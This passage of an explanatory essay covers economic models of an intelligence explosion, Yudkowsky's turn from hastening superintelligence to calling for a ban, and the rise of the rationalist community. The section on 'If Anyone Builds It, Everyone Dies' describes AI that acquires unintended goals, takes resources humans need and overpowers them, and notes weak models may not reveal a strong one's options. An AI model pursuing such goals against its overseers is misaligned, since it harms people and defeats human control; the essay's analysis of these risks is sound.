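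That timetable depends heavily on λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but researchers working side by side usually duplicate some of each other's work. For that reason, Tadepalli caps λ at 1 in his model. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, so growth still explodes, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months.

Chan and colleagues also explain why estimates of r could be too high or too low. AI companies were buying far more computing power during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from the added computing power. If so, r would be lower once the supply of computers stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting these would raise r.

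### Does a bigger workforce make a smarter one?

Most of these studies treat a more efficient AI as a larger workforce, since the same computers can run more copies of it. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion" and not yet an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli similarly objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may never produce the work of a brilliant one.

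Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the workforce does not grow. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

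He measured capability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete half the time, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He estimated that every doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. That put the return on capability at 3.45, though with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 3.45 estimate is well above the threshold of 1, and efficiency was the tighter constraint.

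He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the published ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges only reflect how far published sources disagree. His more useful result is that better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

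In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They took r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. At that value, research effort has to double for software efficiency to double. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, so each point takes roughly 15% more research effort.

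Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The economists consider this an overestimate, and even a fourfold increase comes to only 9% more productivity per point. On these figures the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising and could pass the threshold soon.

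### Would they run out of computers?

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which take computing power, so a million artificial researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can use one in place of the other should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change its mix. Economists measure how easily inputs can be swapped with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs can easily replace each other and below 1 when a shortage of either holds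 back the other.

Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so extra thinking could largely make up for a shortage of computers. Their second assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero. In that case, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments, and software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if new ideas became easier to find.

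Both answers come from the same 27 yearly observations. To get them, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which AI companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress.

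Software progress might also speed up a lot even with a computing bottleneck. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula and assumes that computing and labour are poor substitutes for each other. The formula then implies that even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, but that would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

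A commenter objected that the formula was too pessimistic, because the ratio of researchers to computing power had changed by several powers of ten without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this fairly convincing, but less so if the scarce resource was large experiments, the same assumption that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict some features of large models from very small ones, but nobody has shown how far such predictions can replace full-sized tests.

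### Would slow experiments prevent it?

Experiments also take time. Training a leading model takes about three months, and the model cannot help build the next one until training is finished. In the equation for A, every gain speeds up research immediately, without this delay.

Ord put the delay back in, calling the time for one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that ability can go to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose that every round takes at least three months and doubles ability. At most four rounds fit into a year, so ability grows at most 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two. That is extremely fast, but unlike in Yudkowsky's sum, ability never goes to infinity by a fixed date.

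Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear chain reaction in his 2013 paper, using figures from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new neutrons on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Had all of them emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have grown either way, but the delay gave Fermi time to shut it down.

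Ord doubts that anyone could bring the generation time close to zero. Some rounds take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but he expects the gains from these to run out quickly if the AI itself stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines take over the research, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. Slow experiments are therefore a good argument against literally infinite growth, which Ord suspects nobody in the field expects, but a much weaker one against several years of progress in a few months.

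### Thorstad's critique and the chess curve

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He called it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate to far beyond the human level, and argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied the strong evidence it needs. He also argued that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence seems to grow far more slowly than the computing power behind it.

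Thorstad is right that Good and Chalmers gave little evidence for growth that continues over many generations. The newer estimates do not fully answer him, since they cover a few years or decades of human research and the explosion would have to continue well beyond that. But his point about ideas is weaker than it seems, because chip research still had an r of about 5 even though it became 18 times as labour-intensive.

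In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs grew exponentially. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvements in the designer bring only steady improvements in its designs. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

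Ord replies that the straight line comes from the scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and every 100 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8. A steady rise in Elo is therefore also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are equally correct. A better test uses a unit that matters for the feedback loop, such as how much computing power a program needs to play equally well. Erdil and colleagues used such a unit for chess programs, and their central estimate of 0.83 is below the threshold. That makes chess modest evidence against an explosion, regardless of the shape of the Elo curve.

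### Where would it end?

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could multiply effective computing power by about 10 trillion before reaching physical limits. If recent trends hold, that is worth about four jumps in ability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. They estimate a chance of about 50% that progress would accelerate through software alone once AI does all the research. This rises to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if robots build the chip factories too. All three figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

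Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an explosion far short of the limits of intelligence. Neural networks may be a poor design compared with the best possible one, and the available training data may lack much of what a machine would need to know. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could lose a game that was stacked against it.

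## Why did Yudkowsky turn from hastening superintelligence to opposing it?

Yudkowsky has expected an intelligence explosion since he was a teenager, but his view of what it would do to people has changed. At first he wanted to set one off as soon as possible, with any design that worked. In 2002 he concluded that his own early design would have killed everyone, and that nobody should build a superintelligence before learning how to give it good goals. About twenty years later he decided that nobody was going to learn this in time, and he began to call for a worldwide ban.

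### "As fast as possible"

In *Sites* (1996), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In it he argued that minds smarter than human ones would be incomprehensible, so discussing life after they arrived was pointless. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity "as fast as possible". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he traced this outlook to one sentence by Vinge about history passing beyond human understanding. He wrote that as soon as he read it, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

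By September 1998, when he had just turned 19, Yudkowsky thought he could build the machine himself. He told the list that he would need as much computing power as a human brain has, and the help of a "Manhattan Project". With these, he said, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, such as a large share of the internet of the day, the work would take about ten years. He said he expected the singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it", though he didn't claim to be the only person who could.

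*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to hasten superintelligence. In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself until it became superintelligent.

### The nine principles

Yudkowsky published the *Singularitarian Principles* in the same year and revised them in April 2001. Four of the principles define a singularitarian. The other five describe what most singularitarians believed, but a person could reject any of those five and still be a singularitarian.

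| Principle | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Defining | People may picture the singularity as a boom that ends hunger or as a planet turned into computers, and the difference should hardly affect what they do |
| Activism | Defining | A singularitarian works to bring the singularity about |
| Ultratechnology | Defining | The singularity comes from technology. Anyone who really wants to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist" |
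| Globalism | Defining | A singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of most of humanity, so a plan to become the only god doesn't count |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | The best outcome would be endless growth for every human being, though this may be unattainable |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Humanity's best chance of survival is to create the singularity as fast as possible |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Smarter minds will find moral arguments that humans have missed, so intelligence ranks above any ideology, including this one |
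| Independence | Descriptive | Each person pursues the goal as their own, without leaders, and would carry on if all the others died |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians don't try to stop other people from developing a technology, even one they consider dangerous |

Yudkowsky gave two main arguments for hastening superintelligence. One was that 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could end death, poverty, cruelty and disease. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to live until it arrived.

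The other argument was about survival. Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and he thought this would lead to a very short global war. He believed someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He wanted the superintelligence to come first because, unlike a blindly destructive weapon, it could have a conscience. Delay would not change the choice, and more people would die of old age in the meantime.

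Yudkowsky could use the daily deaths as a reason for speed only because he thought delay made extinction more likely. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, or 0.9% of the world's population in 2001. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about one percentage point, even without counting future generations.

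### Why he opposed bans

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology but also spoke out against banning or regulating it, and he gave four reasons.

- A ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. If the Allies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin.
- For everyone who loves one technology and fears another, somebody else probably has the opposite view. If they sabotage each other, less thoughtful people will end up in charge.
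- Fear spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI.
- He could not trust himself to know which technologies the world was better off without. Suppressing them was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

He made an exception for stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons. He fully supported that, but said that "to suppress their development is suicide". Worley similarly asked readers who feared the singularity to help make the technology safe rather than block it.

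Yudkowsky had held these views since childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled his father's remark that under present laws the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read the science writer Jerry Pournelle, who argued against predictions that the world was about to run out of resources. He learned to see history as a fight between engineers and the people who got in their way. In 2008 he still thought the record partly supported this view. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones.

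### Would a superintelligence be good?

The case for speed also depended on the belief that a superintelligence would be good, or at least do nothing wrong. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote twelve essays about how he lost that belief. They were later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* and are now part of the Sequences.

In 1997 Yudkowsky worked out what he considered a formal argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect what to do. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them. He concluded that building one couldn't be the wrong choice.

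Some invented numbers show the young Yudkowsky's mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has a purpose which any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and follow, and that this outcome is worth 100. He counted the other 90% as zero, so building a superintelligent machine was worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. But people can value their lives even if life has no such purpose. If a machine without that purpose would kill them, and their deaths are as bad as the other outcome is good, building it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100, or −80.

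By his own account, Yudkowsky had confused what humans mean by "right" with a reason that would compel any mind. He had also refused to define intelligence because, as he explained in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, AI researchers tended to choose a narrow definition and then celebrate when they had met it. He came to think that this refusal allowed sloppy reasoning.

Bostrom had raised the main objection in December 1998, in an exchange on the Extropians' list. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that knowing what is good differs from wanting to do it. He therefore wanted designers to give the AI strong moral drives and make it value human survival highly. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers who told a machine to preserve humans, but defined "human" badly, might condemn people to live forever in boredom and pain.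 He wanted to program the AI to seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of values.

Yudkowsky was right that a small mistake in a machine's goals could be disastrous, and he still holds that view. But his alternative, a program that searches for the true morality, had the same weakness. A commenter on Overcoming Bias later pointed out that such a program needs a test for recognising the true morality, and that its designers have to choose the test.

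### From a backup plan to a full stop

In the essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dated his first real doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that superintelligences might not derive any motives from pure logic. He thought this unlikely, but he was a perfectionist and wanted to prepare for the possibility. He also felt he owed it to people like Brian Atkins, who were helping him out of altruism and should not come to regret it. So he began to work out how programmers could write a backup morality into an AI.

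He called the result Friendly AI, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he set out what it would require. Designers could not rely on keeping the machine ignorant or limited, because it might improve itself far beyond the human level, and they could not list the right action for every situation. An ideal Friendly AI would understand what its makers were trying to achieve so well that it would do the right thing even if they had all got it wrong.

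The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* shows him halfway through the change. He still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would include kindness to humans. He admitted that it might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He still recommended speed, and wrote that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating something better might be a less pointless way to die than old age or a nanotechnology war.

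His policies hardly changed either. Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI* marked both regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) with a minus sign in its list of policies. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky criticised himself for keeping nearly all the plans he had based on the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, even after he gave up that assumption. The main plan he dropped was an open-source project in which many people would try anything that looked as if it might work.

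He finally gave up the old view in 2002, while writing a science-fiction story. The story involved a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without any thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also on Overcoming Bias, he explained that he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer events towards a small set of results. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

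One part of such a machine predicts what each action would lead to, another scores the results, and a search finds the action with the highest score. The predictions can be extremely good whatever the scoring rewards, just as a car's navigation system can find the fastest route to any destination. A superintelligence could therefore pursue almost any goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles. Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design, as far as it made sense, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

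The thesis has some support outside his following. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, accepted in a blog post that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge (Caplan 2016). But the thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Most of the later disagreement is about how likely its makers are to give it such goals.

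Late in 2002 Yudkowsky also gave up the plan to start programming as soon as he had the money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had never really believed the future could be lost. He had known that an individual could die, and even that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had treated the singularity as indestructible. He now accepted that even the best available project might kill everyone. He had to say "I'm not ready", which he found humiliating in a field that respected people who had code to show.

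Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied to the essay that this strategy was risky because making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so the cautious project would not finish first. Another commenter answered that finishing sooner was pointless if nobody knew the plan was safe. Both were right, and a careful project could not protect anyone if a careless one finished before it. Only an agreement among all the projects could do that, and Yudkowsky did not yet propose one.

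Most of this story comes from Yudkowsky's memory, which he distrusted. He said he could hardly bear to read his old writing and wasn't sure of the order of events, and one commenter placed most of the change about a year earlier. The old messages fit his account fairly well, except that he had already accepted in September 1998 that a superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms. He thought then that if it did so, it would be right to, so the possibility gave him no reason to slow down.

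### From building it to banning it

For many years after 2002, Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. Roughly, it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, the Singularity Institute's purpose was now to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. On his website, Yudkowsky declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

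But in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he still described his mission as solving the problem of Friendly AI directly. He also remained sceptical of governments. In 2008 he thought the standard warnings about regulation were "more or less correct", and in a 2016 Scientific American interview he doubted that any law could delay AI for long. For a time he hoped that a small group would use a limited but powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

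Yudkowsky came to support a ban only after he lost hope of solving the problem in time. MIRI had not found a method it trusted, while AI companies were making rapid progress with large neural networks, which they train on huge amounts of data and only partly understand. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, with the goal of an international halt.

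In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, all humans will die. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust a neural network until it performs well, and it ends up with whatever goals happened to produce that performance.
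2. Those goals can come apart from what the developers wanted once the AI has new options. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar helped them survive, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and without human interference, so a superintelligence would take resources that people need to live.
4. People would lose the conflict, and they would not get a second attempt.

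Critics mostly attack the second and fourth steps. Developers can test and correct an AI many times as it becomes more capable, which evolution could not do with humans, so its goals might end up close enough to theirs. Its first dangerous mistakes might also be small enough to survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that testing a weak AI reveals little about one strong enough to win, because the stronger one will have options the weak one never had. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone will die. Even so, someone who put the risk at 10% could reasonably support a ban.

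The book also proposes a treaty to put advanced AI chips under international monitoring. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 unless they were monitored. Countries would ban research into more efficient AI methods and be prepared to destroy illegal data centres. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a similar draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead. By December 2026 countries had not agreed on any such halt, and companies were still training more capable models.

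### Which premises changed?

Yudkowsky kept several of his early views when he reversed his position. He still thinks that superintelligence is possible, that it would decide the future and that a good one would be wonderful. He also kept Globalism, his 2001 argument that forces so powerful would affect all humans in the same way, so no individual or group could expect to benefit alone. The title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also predicts a shared outcome, in this case extinction.

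Yudkowsky's values changed less than his expectations. In 2001 he was willing to see humanity die for "something better". On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Soares answer people who still think that way. They say they have "broad cosmopolitan values" and consider it a tragedy that AIs would not fulfil them. They expect humanity's successor to be worthless, like the useless tools that his 1997 design would have made.

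Two of Yudkowsky's premises changed. He no longer thinks that a superintelligence would probably be ethical, or that delay makes the outcome worse. Extra time could help in several ways, and he and Soares favour using it to make humans more intelligent, so that they can solve the problem later. He was already interested in this in December 2002, when he said he would like to see research on human enhancement if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and find a way around the legal obstacles.

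By the earlier calculation, each year of delay means about 55 million deaths that a friendly superintelligence would have prevented. That toll is small if the alternative is the near-certain death of all eight billion people. It would matter much more to someone who put the danger at 2% and thought a year's delay would reduce it only to 1.9%, because that reduction would save eight million lives on average, far fewer than 55 million.

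### Would a ban drive the work into secrecy?

The strongest of Yudkowsky's old objections was that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it. Part of the answer is that a country that secretly builds nuclear weapons gains power over its rivals, whereas one that builds a hostile superintelligence destroys itself as well. If every government believed this, none would have a reason to cheat. But a ruler who thought his own scientists could control the machine would still be tempted.

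The treaty therefore also depends on enforcement, where AI differs from the nanotechnology that worried him in 2001. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and satellites could find the buildings. These checks would resemble the controls on nuclear material that he already supported in 2001, when he still opposed any attempt to stop development itself.

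Monitoring chips would work less well over time, because AI methods keep getting more efficient. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today and efficiency keeps growing at Tadepalli's estimated rate of 2.5-fold a year, the same run would need about 100 chips after five years. After eight years it would need fewer than seven, which is below the proposed limit.

The ban on research into better methods is supposed to prevent this. It would probably slow progress a great deal, since most researchers now rely on large companies and published results. But such research needs far less equipment than training a leading model, so inspectors would have more trouble finding it. A government that wanted to cheat could do the research in secret first and acquire the chips only when it needed very few.

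## How did the rationalist community grow out of the singularitarian movement?

The rationalist community grew out of Yudkowsky's search for people who could help him with Friendly AI. After years of arguing about AI on mailing lists, he decided that most of his readers reasoned too poorly to follow the argument, so he began teaching reasoning instead. The lessons drew a much larger audience than the lists had, including people who cared little about AI.

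### From the Extropians to SL4

Several of the people involved first met on the Extropians' mailing list. About 2,000 people sent it 130,000 messages over about eight years, on subjects including AI, nanotechnology, morality and Mars, according to *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, which announced a searchable archive in 2026. In September 1998 Robin Hanson, the economist who had challenged Yudkowsky's four-year calculation, ran a debate there about Vinge's singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone he invited, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

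Seven months later Yudkowsky started his Singularitarians list. He repeated three common complaints about the Extropians: they talked too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many of their posts were poor. He screened every applicant for the new list, though he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. He also excluded philosophy and "personal improvement techniques", both of which later became main subjects on LessWrong.

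In February 2000 he opened another list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The name came from a scale he had published in 1999, which ranked people by the most extreme technology they could hear about calmly.

| Level | What a person can discuss calmly | Typical group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | The general public |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Early adopters of new technology |
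| 2 | An end to ageing, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | Superintelligence and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky explained in October 2000 that the scale measured what no longer shocked a person, rather than what they knew about. He joked that New Age believers were at about level −3, because pyramids could still impress them. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, promoted the scale as a means of persuasion. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, it calls the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering" (the deliberate spreading of ideas) and recommends careful wording to move people up a level.

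People usually did move up the levels, and those at the top took this as progress towards the truth. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on LessWrong, called this pattern a sign of bad reasoning, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The post blamed the habit of picturing one future instead of many. Suppose a beginner gives a 20% chance each to nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion, while an expert gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But if they picture only what is more likely than not, the beginner sees no new technology and the expert sees nanotechnology, so the expert seems to be at a higher level. The post exempted level 4, which depends on a single technology. A former singularitarian replied that the levels had only measured comfort, and that he could happily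 discuss the wildest scenarios without believing them.

SL4 remained close to the Extropians. It held its first live chat in February 2002 on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. In the invitation, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics", though within five years he was writing almost entirely about the basics.

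### Why did Yudkowsky turn to teaching?

Yudkowsky often complained on SL4 that people could not think in ways he found obviously rational, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. He tried to teach them Bayes' rule, failed, and withdrew to work on AI. When that went too slowly, he set out to teach the skills that AI safety research requires. He meant to continue until the community could train new researchers without him, and then return to research.

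Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in *Rationality*, a 2009 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that many causes win more support when people think more clearly, and that his institute was an extreme case. After years of getting stuck, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In programming, to recurse is to pause a task to solve a smaller problem it depends on.

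In 2011 Yudkowsky said that people could not see why AI research mattered more than a charity for sick kittens until they knew about errors such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a small problem and a huge one. In one study, people offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. He added that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

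People often compare the singularity to a religion when they first hear about it. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange with a New York Times reporter, thought this reaction was wrong and suspected that it was part of the reason Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write the Sequences.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the 21 contributors named on an early version of the site. Six of them, including Hanson, had been on his 1998 invitation list for the singularity debate. But the 21 also included philosophers and economists from outside that circle, so the blog was never purely singularitarian.

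Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, posting almost every day for long stretches. They cover probability, cognitive biases, evolution, quantum physics and ethics. In February 2009 he moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays and vote on other people's. Some of the first users came from SL4.

LessWrong users were asked not to discuss the singularity or human-level AI until the end of April 2009, so that these subjects would not take over before the community had formed. The rule fits Yudkowsky's stated plan to teach reasoning first. It also meant the earliest newcomers joined a site about reasoning.

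The site's backers, however, had a strong interest in superintelligence. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had started a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist, recommended LessWrong to the list's members in March 2010. He described it as sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, and "effectively 'owned'" by Yudkowsky. He also saw "a very strong correlation" between interest in his list's subject and interest in the singularity. This suggests that the same names appear on so many of these lists partly because people who liked one strange and abstract idea often liked others too.

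### What did the newcomers want?

In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that "not all the rationalists I create will be interested in my own project", and that this was fine. He hoped that campaigners for atheism or the legalisation of marijuana would teach reasoning too, so that each cause would gain some supporters from the others' efforts. To make this work, he asked everyone to stop claiming in general discussion that their own project was the most important, though they could argue about that in a separate forum.

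*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015, reached people who might never have read an essay about Bayes' rule. In the novel, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. The novel also brought the institute volunteers. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked Ethan Dickinson, who had discovered rationality through the story. His interest had grown over several years, and he was now transcribing talks from the institute's conference. When the institute later asked donors who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the organization, four named the novel.

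Sheon Han, a writer who found LessWrong in 2015, recalls in *Rat Traps* that he loved books that mix science with the humanities, and that the Sequences gave him a pleasure he could not get from literary magazines. He followed several rationalist blogs for years but never went to a meetup or joined the discussions on LessWrong. He mentions the rationalists' worry about AI almost in passing, as one of many subjects on the blogs.

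Yudkowsky had planned the path that Dickinson took and said he would accept the one that Han took. These cases cannot show which path was more common, because a newsletter naturally features the volunteers who stayed, while people like Han leave few traces in an organisation's records.

### How did the organisations share people and money?

The Singularity Institute counted LessWrong among its programmes. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote in the December 2012 newsletter that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years, through LessWrong, its conference and other projects. It had aimed to build up supporters and a pool of possible researchers. Muehlhauser declared that this had succeeded well enough for the institute to turn to research.

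Muehlhauser had been one of LessWrong's leading writers. The same newsletter lists original research from the site, including Benja Fallenstein's work on how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It also names Fallenstein as a new research associate of the institute. Another new associate, Mihály Barasz, had attended a week-long workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI and was one of eight donors who together offered to match up to $115,000 in gifts. The institute had also updated more than 120 pages of LessWrong's wiki, mostly to give background on AI risk.

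The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began as a spin-off of the institute. Its founders filed the paperwork for a separate nonprofit in July 2011 and chose its name the following spring. One founder, Anna Salamon, had worked at the institute and written about AI risk with Yudkowsky. The two organisations raised money separately from the end of 2012, but they still shared helpers. Katie Hartman, for example, designed both websites (MIRI, 2013).

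They also shared a large funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. In 2016 it granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, and another $304,000 for a summer programme. It gave the institute $500,000 that year, despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. By July 2022 its grants to the institute had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

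CFAR, which had taken over the institute's rationality teaching, taught techniques that anyone could use, such as ways to form better habits and estimate probabilities. But in December 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on the thinking skills of people working to reduce the risk from AI, returning to Yudkowsky's original reason for teaching rationality.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute held a conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. Many of its speakers came from outside the movement. The first summit, at Stanford University, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposed the transhumanists' goals. By 2012 a good deal of the programme was about human reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work on biases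 had inspired much of the Sequences, spoke that year, as did Vinge and Julia Galef, a co-founder of CFAR.

Yudkowsky connected the two subjects in his 2009 talk, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If an AI disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of an AI disaster that starts in a military laboratory cannot be higher than 10%.

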